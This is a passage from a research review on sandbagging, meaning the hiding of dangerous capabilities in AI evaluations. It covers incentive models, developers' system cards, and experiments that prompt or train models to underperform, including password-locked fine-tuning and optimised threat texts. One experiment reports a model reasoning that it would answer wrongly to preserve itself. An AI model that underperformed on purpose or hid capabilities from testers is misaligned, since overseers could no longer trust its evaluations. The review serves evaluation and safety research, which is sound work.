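Concealed cheating yields more than open cheating whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than *h*. On a task that no one can solve honestly, the alternative to cheating is to give up, which yields nothing, so the penalty ends the cheating only if *d*ₖ is greater than 1 − *h* − *k*. Suppose that *h* and *k* are both 0.05 and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but 30% of concealed cheating. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.60. To make giving up the best choice, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. Meanwhile, the monitor detects fewer cheats, and the developer may believe that the penalty has worked.

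Hochberg's result applies to test scores only by analogy. An unlearning method that penalises a model for showing knowledge resembles a monitor that penalises visible cheating, and the general-knowledge target rewards the model for keeping any knowledge it doesn't show. An important difference is that an unlearning method can act directly on a model's internal workings as well as on its answers. But when training responds only to answers, the theory gives no reason to expect the knowledge to be removed.

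### A model that expects a high score to be costly

The remaining possibility is that the model itself holds back. Economists have studied the same behaviour in people and call it the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses economic planning in which a firm's current performance helps to set its future targets. A firm that performs well earns more now but faces a harder target later, so it may benefit from holding back.

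Factory workers had drawn the same conclusion decades earlier. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a tyre plant employee from a 1931 study. When workers paid by the piece raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company promptly cut the rate. After that, they made sure to earn no more than $7, although they could have done much more.

In Charness and colleagues' model, a skilled worker can earn more by underperforming at first. The worker can produce 100 units at an effort cost of 50, or 50 units at an effort cost of 12.5, and keeps the output after paying the firm a fee. The fee can be as high as 25 for a worker the firm believes to be unskilled and 50 for one it knows to be skilled. Over two equal periods, a worker who shows full ability at once earns 100 − 50 − 25 = 25 in the first and nothing in the second, because the fee rises to 50. A worker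 who holds back at first earns 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5, then 25 by working fully in the second period, for a total of 37.5.

These workers gave up pay in the first period to protect their pay in the second. A lower-is-safer benchmark requires no such sacrifice, because a low score brings a better result now and lighter treatment later. The ratchet effect should therefore be stronger there, both for a developer and for a model that takes future restrictions into account.

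Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, applies this reasoning to AI evaluation. A model with capability *η* chooses how well to perform, and a higher score makes deployment less likely. The model gains *B* from deployment and discounts that future gain by a factor *δ*. The score affects the decision with probability *ω*, and each extra unit of score then lowers the chance of deployment by *ν*. Underperforming has a cost of its own, equal to half the square of the gap, so a model with nothing at stake shows its full ability. Balancing the cost against the gain gives

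best score = *η* − *δBων*

or zero if that number is negative. With *η* = 0.8, *δB* = 0.5, *ω* = 1 and *ν* = 0.6, the model scores 0.5. If the score affects the decision only half the time, the model scores 0.65. The test in Tian's model measures performance perfectly. The score is misleading only because of the use that people make of it, and the more they use it, the more misleading it becomes.

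The gap between capability and score in this formula doesn't depend on capability. A model with a capability of 0.9 would score 0.6 under the same conditions, so it would still rank above the weaker one. Comparisons between models could therefore remain accurate even when this form of sandbagging makes a fixed cut-off unreliable, but only if every model had the same amount to gain from deployment.

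Bergemann and colleagues study an overseer who limits what an AI agent may do according to the capability it demonstrates. They find that agents have no reason to hide capability only if the limit never gets tighter as demonstrated capability rises. Suppose the ideal limit is 0.6 for a weak model and 0.5 for a stronger one whose aims differ more from the overseer's. The stronger model can get the looser limit of 0.6 by deliberately failing the harder tests. If more capable models are more misaligned, the overseer does no better by testing them than by giving them all the same limit. If more capable models are better aligned, the ideal limits rise with capability, and testing works as well as if the overseer had full information.

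This theory implies that a release rule that adds restrictions as scores rise would encourage underperformance. However, the theory assumes that the overseer learns only what the agent chooses to demonstrate, and Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for drawing out hidden ability could change the result. It also assumes that the agent responds to the consequences of a test. The agent needn't have desires like a person's, since on one reading "preferences" are just shorthand for coherent behaviour. It needn't have a hostile aim either. In another example from *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a company trains a model to value profit. The model has read that evaluations are expensive and that models must stay below a threshold to pass, so it underperforms to save the company money.

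### What works against the incentive

Developers make money by showing what their models can do, so a company that made its model look weak at biology or programming could lose customers to a rival. Competition does counteract the ratchet effect in laboratory experiments. When Charness and colleagues let workers and firms change partners between periods, workers almost stopped holding back. But this worked in part because a skilled worker could leave a firm that was about to raise the fee, and an AI company can't leave a national regulator so easily. Commercial pressure also varies by subject. Skill at finding software flaws sells well, while few customers choose a model for its knowledge of nerve agents. The most profitable model would therefore be strong in general and look weak only on the hazardous questions.

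A leading model with a beginner's score in virology would look odd, because scores on hazardous and general knowledge normally rise together, as Ren and colleagues found. Faking ordinary weakness convincingly is also difficult. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) reports only "mediocre success" in training a model to give the answers that a weaker model would give. This is an obstacle to concealing knowledge, at least with the methods and models of that time. It is less of an obstacle for a developer that announces it has removed the knowledge, because the announcement explains the low score whether or not the removal worked.

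Outside testing directly raises the chance of detection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers have a structural conflict of interest when they assess themselves, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, and that independent auditors can separate the assessment from commercial incentives. In the worked example, one tester with a 10% chance of finding the hidden capability was not enough to make hiding it worse for the developer than removing it. Three testers with independent 10% chances will find it 27% of the time, which raises the expected loss from hiding to about 13.6, above the loss from removal. If all three use the same public questions and prompts, their chances are not independent, and the second and third testers add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

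Some low scores are legitimate. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, and says so, is using a safeguard as intended. Ferrara's definition excludes such a model because the developer declares the change in behaviour and the model refuses in ordinary use as well as in the test. The same refusals become misleading if the developer reports them as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

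## What developers' published evaluations show

Developers have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capability, but it takes evidence to show whether any of them has acted on it. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards (also called model cards), the reports developers publish with new models to describe their safety tests and conclusions. This evidence is observational. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work under the same conditions.

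System cards contain many weak or poorly explained tests, but there appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately lowering a model's score on a dangerous-capability test.

### Conclusions without a stated threshold

In spring 2025, several companies concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities without saying which scores would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. o3 neared the maximum score on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but still placed them below its High threshold and did not explain why these results fell short.

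OpenAI's reasoning on cyberattacks had a similar gap. The company argued that its models could not solve enough professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden string, but it did not say how many would be enough. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, but for one set of three simulated networks it reported only that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

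Even a published threshold can be hard to interpret. In a trial of whether Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so, as Epoch AI pointed out, the threshold would seem to be 125%. No model could have crossed it if the scale stopped at 100%, but the scale may have gone above 100%, since Anthropic had not published it.

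### How much the score depends on the tester

Companies also test whether their models can automate AI research, which many of them treat as a dangerous capability. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The reliability of such a claim depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities, and earlier tests in this area show that elicitation can greatly affect the results.

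RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks. On a subset of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the model before it, often called Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it did not explain the difference.

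Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at each AI research task. Google DeepMind initially did the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. The score rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts.

A simple formula shows why the effect can be so large. If a model succeeds on a given attempt with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is

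1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 8, this comes to about 73%. DeepMind's figures are graded scores, not success rates, so the formula does not reproduce its calculation. But it shows how a model that usually fails can still be useful to someone who can make several attempts and recognise the good one.

None of this is evidence that DeepMind meant to make its model look weak. It published the higher figure itself, which a company with that aim would not do. Testers may also have allowed only one attempt because each extra attempt takes computing time. Even many attempts may not reveal everything a model can do, because fine-tuning it before the test can bring out abilities that prompts miss.

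### What companies disclose about their tests

Three reviews compare companies more systematically. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests in the latest model cards of eight companies. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any. Anthropic described ten tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

Epoch AI accepts that companies may leave out details that would help an attacker, but that would not explain why a company withholds the range of possible scores or its elicitation method. Epoch AI also notes that companies have an incentive to underreport biological capabilities or test them too little. It presents this incentive as a reason to trust outside testers more, and does not accuse any company of acting on it.

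The Future of Life Institute compared the same kind of disclosures from eight companies in late 2025, when the leading models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The table below shows how many reported testing in each area and how many gave details of elicitation, according to the institute's entries.

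| Area | Reported testing | Gave elicitation details |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 3 |
| Automated AI research | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI gave elicitation details in all three areas. For biology, Anthropic's included tools, extended reasoning and "helpful-only" versions of the model. Google DeepMind gave such details for cyberattacks and AI research but not for weapons. xAI had published nothing on biological risk at the time of Epoch AI's review. It had since reported results on WMDP, a text-only VCT and another biology benchmark, but gave no elicitation details. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons but did not disclose their method or scope. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported no tests in any of the three areas.

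These counts measure disclosure, so they may understate the work of a company that tests carefully but publishes little. Still, outsiders could not judge most of the weapons results, because only two of the five companies that reported such testing described how they tried to get the model's best performance.

The third review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded 12 companies on the promises in their safety policies rather than on test results. In this review for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, the researchers scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

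To see what was already feasible, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company with all of these scores would get 51% overall, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies set risk limits and turn them into measurable thresholds. So the companies could not fix this part just by copying one another. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

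The grades assess companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. They also compare a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. A low grade is therefore poor evidence that a company's tests are weak, but better evidence that its policy would do little to stop weak testing, especially where the company commits only to steps it "may consider" or will take "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Violations will be harder to prove when the policy is vague.

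Some practices had improved by 2026, as OpenAI's railfree version of GPT-5.6 and its refusal-corrected score for GPT-6 Astra show. Time pressure remained a problem even inside the companies. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure" in its account of the release decision.

### Outside evaluators' access

Independent testers could check a developer's results, but they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), several testers described worsening conditions, and some said they now had days to study a model instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they reach the cap before they can run large tests.

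Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies' goodwill and have to "stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. The article gives no example of a company cutting off a tester over a critical finding, but a tester who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be careful about criticising the current one.

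Good tests have also become expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, says one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

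A shorter or smaller test usually reveals less of what a model can do, so these limits lower scores, which suits a developer hoping for a low result. The limits also have an innocent explanation, since companies are racing to release models and a long outside review would delay the releases.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to make evaluators' access to models less dependent on companies' goodwill. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the versions with the fewest safety measures. A company is exempt if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exemption could be a problem if the proof of safety relies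 on low scores from the company's own evaluations.

Government testers have found high capabilities in unreleased or restricted models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Both companies had let an independent tester measure a capability that could lead to new restrictions.

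### When refusals block the measurement

A public model's safeguards may stop evaluators from testing it, even though they have access. SaferAI had this problem in 2026 when it compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report of SaferAI's findings. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

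The account is secondhand, but it fits what was publicly known about Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released the model with safeguards that automatically detect and block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. The company also ran a Cyber Verification Program. SaferAI's difficulty may mean only that the safeguards worked as intended.

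The missing result is more important because of a second change Anthropic had made. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, and that these were less advanced than Mythos Preview's. That difference could come from the training or from Opus 4.7 being less capable in general. An outside tester who gets only refusals can't tell which, or check whether the training removed the ability or only made it harder to bring out.

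Anthropic's statement that it tried to make a model worse at something dangerous is the closest any developer has publicly come to describing the behaviour the theory predicts. This was not sandbagging, because Anthropic did it openly and aimed to reduce the capability itself.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark that scores models separately on useful and threatening cyber work, recorded 5,614 refusals from closed models. In 5,586 of these, or 99.5%, the provider's content filter stopped the request or the provider switched to a different model. Only 28 were explicit refusals by the model being tested. The refusals therefore reveal very little about the models themselves.

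In the main comparison, three open-weight models had the highest scores for both useful and threatening work. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the closed models' lower threat scores did not reflect weaker hacking ability. It had the lowest rate of correctly complying with requests, yet in one configuration it scored 66.2% for useful work, ahead of DeepSeek's 63.1%. The authors say its strong cyber capabilities made up for its low compliance rate.

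Refusals can also use up a tester's limited access. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate, but Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of 246,873 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) before a refusal ended the attempt. A thousand such refusals would use nearly 250 million tokens without measuring what the model could do. Developers could avoid this by giving testers an unfiltered version, or by publishing results from before and after the safeguards were applied.

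### Developers that reported high capability

Several companies have announced dangerous capabilities in their models and accepted restrictions as a result, which would be unlikely if companies routinely hid such capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Epoch AI judged that decision largely justified, even though the tests did not prove that the danger was real. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, months after it had placed o3 below that level. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

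In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyber exploits without human help. The company limited the release to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai did something similar that August, although it later published its model's weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those controls between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Their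 finding is about Z.ai's safeguards and does not suggest that Z.ai understated what GLM-5.3 could do.

The cyber announcements are weaker evidence of candour than they appear, because skill at finding software flaws is also a selling point. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and published its score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill. A company may even exaggerate a model's ability when a high score helps sales. Z.ai had placed the earlier GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that the center had created.

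The biology decisions are stronger evidence, since knowledge of pathogens has little commercial appeal and the extra protections cost money. But a claim of low capability would have invited questions, because models were already beating expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A company could more easily hide an ability that no public benchmark measures.

### Whether any developer has sandbagged

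The reviews document missing information, low numbers of attempts and unexplained thresholds. Deliberate underperformance could produce all of these, but so could haste, a small testing budget or a wish to keep dangerous details private. An invented example shows how little a thin report should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 5% of developers deliberately weaken their tests, and that 90% of those developers publish no details of their elicitation. Suppose also that 60% of the other developers publish none, for innocent reasons. The probability that a developer with a thin report is weakening its tests is then

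(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

The missing details raise the probability only from 5% to 7%. A detailed report is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 1.3% on the same figures. An honest company can therefore gain by describing its elicitation, even though leaving it out does not prove deception.

The lack of a documented case also calls for caution, because reviewers of system cards mostly read what companies choose to publish. Similarly, a review of Volkswagen's published emissions results would have found nothing wrong before its cars were measured on the road. Stronger evidence would be an internal document, testimony from an employee, or an outside tester getting a much higher score from the same model and then learning that the developer had known how to do so. In METR's RE-Bench result, an outside tester did get a much higher score, but nothing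 public suggests that Anthropic knew how to get that score and chose not to.

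## Experiments with models instructed or trained to score low

Some researchers deliberately make a model underperform, because a low score alone doesn't show what the model could have scored. They measure its normal accuracy, instruct or train it to do badly, and measure again. These experiments show whether a model can selectively hide a capability, but not whether it would do so without such instructions or training.

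### Failing only on hazardous questions

The first systematic study was *AI Sandbagging*, which van der Weij and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025. They prompted leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly only on tests of dangerous knowledge. They also fine-tuned smaller models to hide such knowledge unless the prompt contained a password.

The prompt told the model that it was taking a test of hazardous knowledge and that some of the questions were harmless. It instructed the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might help someone make a weapon or commit a cybercrime. The hazardous questions came from WMDP, and the harmless ones from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. If the prompt had made the model worse at everything, its scores would have fallen on all three benchmarks.

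GPT-4 lost more than 25 percentage points in each of WMDP's three subjects but largely kept its scores on the harmless tests. Claude 3 Opus lost about 30 points on the chemistry questions, compared with 4 and 7 points on the two harmless tests.

A 2026 replication gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, using Inspect, AISI's testing toolkit. The replication covered 3,663 questions from WMDP, 13,937 from MMLU and 1,140 from CommonsenseQA. The table shows how many percentage points each model's scores fell.

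| Test | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 3 | More than 25 |
| WMDP chemistry | 31 | More than 25 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 7 | 8 |
| MMLU | Little or none | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Little or none | 1 |

GPT-5.4 Mini behaved much as GPT-4 had, except in cybersecurity, where its score fell far less. It may have classified fewer of those questions as hazardous.

Sonnet 5's 3-point loss in biology is harder to interpret. The model refused more than half of the biology questions, and the replication, like the original study, excluded refusals from its accuracy figures. If Sonnet 5 refused the questions that looked most dangerous, it mostly answered questions that the prompt told it to answer correctly. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that it resisted the instruction.

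Models can also underperform depending on a question's apparent setting rather than its subject. Another experiment rewrote WMDP biology questions in the style of a formal exam and of a casual chat message, with 200 questions in each style. It gave three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a few sentences of instructions to answer wrongly only if a question looked like part of a laboratory's pre-release testing. Each model's accuracy was at least a third lower on the formal versions than on the casual ones. GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual versions as it had without the instructions.

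All of these models were instructed or trained to score low. Their results show that they can control their output by subject or setting, so a developer who wanted a misleading score could get one. The results don't show whether the models had any motive of their own, because an obedient model with no stake in the outcome would behave the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously.

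### Hitting a chosen score

A developer trying to stay below a threshold would want a score just under it, because a very low score would look suspicious. Van der Weij and colleagues reported that both leading and smaller models could be prompted or fine-tuned to target specific scores.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with prompts in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They asked newer models to answer 250 four-choice reasoning questions at a stated percentage of their ability.

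| Requested share of normal accuracy | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | No result |

When asked to score 60%, both models should have scored about 58%, but they stayed above 90%. When asked for 40%, they fell far below the target. One likely difficulty is that a model that sees each question separately can't count how many it has already missed. To score 60%, it would have to miss four questions in ten at random, or follow a rule such as missing the harder ones.

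The lowest scores would also reveal that the models were underperforming on purpose, since 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250 and blind guessing would produce about 62.

The wording of the request makes a large difference, which may be why the two studies disagree. When Gan and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to imitate a weak model, it still scored about 97%. When they told it to answer as a beginner student, its score fell to 32%, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four answer letters. The same student role lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by only about 7 points.

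Education researchers have run into the same difficulty because they want AI models to stand in for real students. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models asked to play students scored almost perfectly on a reading test, while real pupils averaged 68.7%. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) tested seven baseline methods with three models on SAT algebra questions. Accuracy stayed within 14 points of the ceiling for every type of student, including the weakest.

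Because of these failures, a simple prompt is an unreliable way to make a model look genuinely weak. The failures matter less to a developer who can try many prompts and keep whichever one produces the desired score.

### Searching for a prompt that lowers the score

Chaudhary (2026) automated this kind of search in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*. The tested models worked in a simulated file system, where they could read one file of questions and another of documentation about the test. The documentation in the control condition said that a low score would lead to unlearning, while a simple handwritten version said that a high score would.

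A second AI model then rewrote the handwritten version up to 10 times. After each attempt, it received the tested model's accuracy on 20 questions. The rewritten texts included invented technical analyses, warnings of irreversible damage and testimonials from models that had supposedly lost their abilities. For the final comparison, Chaudhary used 600 questions per condition, or 164 for HumanEval, a programming test.

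The handwritten version had little effect, and no model lost more than 4.4 points on any test. The optimised versions often had a very large effect. The table gives accuracy in the control condition and then with the optimised text.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 99.8% → 26.5% | 97.8% → 4.0% | 98.2% → 8.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.7% → 17.5% | 93.2% → 39.8% | 96.0% → 23.2% |
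| Science and mathematics questions from MMLU | 80.3% → 57.3% | 81.8% → 68.2% | 73.5% → 33.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 87.2% → 86.6% | 82.9% → 54.9% | 86.6% → 0.0% |

A tester who had tried only the handwritten text would have concluded that these models don't underperform under pressure, although they did with other texts. The models are also fairly old, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

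After GPT-4o mini read the optimised text, its written reasoning showed an intention to fail on nearly all the MMLU questions it had answered correctly in the control condition, but it still gave the right answer on 78% of them. In one case, it wrote that it would choose a wrong option to preserve itself, then submitted the correct one. On arithmetic, it almost always carried out its plan to fail.

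Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves and not just following instructions, partly because the handwritten text also gave them a reason to score low but had no effect. However, the handwritten text only described a consequence, while at least one optimised text, written for Claude 3.5 Haiku, also contained a direct order not to exceed 10% accuracy. These two texts therefore differ in the threat, the emotional pressure and the presence of an order.

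GPT-4o mini and Llama gave 2,419 answers that were wrong only under the optimised text. Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind each one with the reasoning the same model had written in the control condition. In 99.3% of cases, the replaced reasoning had discussed the test or a strategy for it, and the replacement restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that the written plan caused the error, but it doesn't identify the motive. A model obeying an order to fail would also write a plan to fail, and would also recover if somebody replaced the plan with a correct solution.

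### Favouring a position instead of avoiding the answer

Psychologists test for faked memory loss with two-choice questions. Someone who remembers nothing should still get about half of them right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the same idea on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

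The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so random guessing scores 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers in total. One instruction was to underperform, as if the model were much weaker.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%. The instruction to fail had little effect on Qwen and Phi. Llama followed it, but mostly by favouring certain letters. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, whereas without the instruction its answers were spread almost evenly over the ten letters. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, Llama was 32.7 percentage points more accurate with the instruction than without it.

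Some of these models can avoid correct answers when given a different instruction. Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, on about 167 questions per subject. Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%, while Llama never fell below chance. Qwen and Phi could evidently identify enough correct answers to avoid them, but did not interpret "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

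Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the order in which MMLU-Pro lists its options. Cacioli (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, using the same three models and 2,000 questions. Each question was presented with its options in the original order and in a rotated order, for another 24,000 answers. The instruction to fail lowered Llama's accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%, but lowered Qwen's and Phi's by only 1.3 and 2.5 points.

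Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions with the options in their original order and for 49.9% after the rotation, even though the rotation moved every option. In the rotated version, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. The strength of the preference for E is less certain, since Llama chose E for 31.8% of the questions in their original form in the pilot.

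The preference also shows up only in the totals. Llama gave the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. It seems to have favoured a group of letters overall without applying a fixed rule to each question.

A rough calculation shows how this lowers the score. Suppose that Llama answers a share *m* of the questions by position, getting 10% of them right, and answers the rest normally, getting 38% right. Then

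0.38(1 − *m*) + 0.10*m* = 0.217

which gives *m* ≈ 0.58. Llama would need to ignore the content of a little over half of the questions. If it ignored the content of all of them, it would score about 10%, the same as a model that knew nothing.

WMDP questions have four options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score about 25%, which is also the score that unlearning methods aim for. Larger models don't necessarily answer this way, since Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below chance in the experiment by Gan and colleagues.

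### Training a model to hide an ability

A prompt is an unreliable way to hide a capability, because a tester who controls the whole prompt can leave the instruction out. Fine-tuning avoids this by putting the behaviour into the model's weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) sets out a standard method for this kind of fine-tuning.

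In their programming experiment, they began with a capable model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, and trained it on GPT-4's solutions to make it as good as possible. They also took a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, and trained it to imitate the strong model's answers. Without this step, the weak model often made no real attempt at a problem. They then built a training set from both models' answers:

{problem → weak answer} ∪ {password + problem + password → strong answer}

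Finally, they fine-tuned the original capable model on the combined set. The result is a password-locked model, which writes good programs when given the password and otherwise makes the kind of mistakes Pythia-1B would make. Greenblatt and colleagues built similar locks for mathematics, explaining errors in programs, a simple artificial task and multiple-choice questions. The datasets for the four main tasks ranged from 3,726 to 15,439 problems. Because the researchers know how well the model performs with the password, they can measure how much of that performance a tester recovers without it.

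*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) locked eleven models using only 160 to 240 questions. A developer can also lock a model without having the test. Van der Weij and colleagues trained their models on artificial questions about hazardous subjects, and the locked models also hid their knowledge on WMDP, which they had not seen in training. Keeping a dangerous-knowledge test's questions secret therefore gives less protection than it might seem to, since a developer who knows the subject can write similar ones.

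Some newer locks also disturb the model's internal workings. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a "circuit-broken" lock. The researchers first train an ordinary password lock, then retrain the model so that activity in its middle layers moves away from its usual pattern when the password is absent. The paper's 48 locked or prompted models give researchers harder cases for testing unlocking methods.

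Gan and colleagues wanted a lock that could be set to any score. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and stored the resulting changes separately from the original weights. If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ for the changes, the adjusted model is

*W*(α) = *W* + αΔ

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and raising it makes the model worse. The team used half of the reasoning questions to find the right α for each target score, then tested it on the other half. The model scored 72.2% when the target was 71.1%, and 55.9% when the target was 53.3%. The settings were much less accurate on other tests. When the team applied the 53.3% setting to two public benchmarks, the model's scores missed the requested level by an average of 14.2 points.

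Even with the right score, the adjusted model imitated the smaller one poorly on multiple-choice questions. At an overall accuracy of about 75%, it still answered 41% of the hardest third correctly, compared with 15% for the smaller model. It also favoured the letter D, much as Llama had favoured E. At the strongest settings, 97% of its new errors were Ds. Two Llama models that received the same training favoured A instead. The training had lowered scores the easy way, by making one letter more likely whatever the question.

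This fits the "mediocre success" that van der Weij and colleagues had in making one model give another's answers, but the limit isn't general. When the task was to call software tools in a structured format, with no letters to favour, the adjusted Qwen model's errors closely resembled the smaller model's. Gan and colleagues could not confirm this in a second family of models. Cacioli also cites a 2025 contest in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to catch them. The sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat detection methods based only on accuracy.

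A password-locked model realistically represents what a dishonest developer could build. Like the researchers, such a developer could choose which subject to hide, train the model on weak answers and keep the password for itself or its customers. The experiments show that this is feasible and cheap, at least with small open models.

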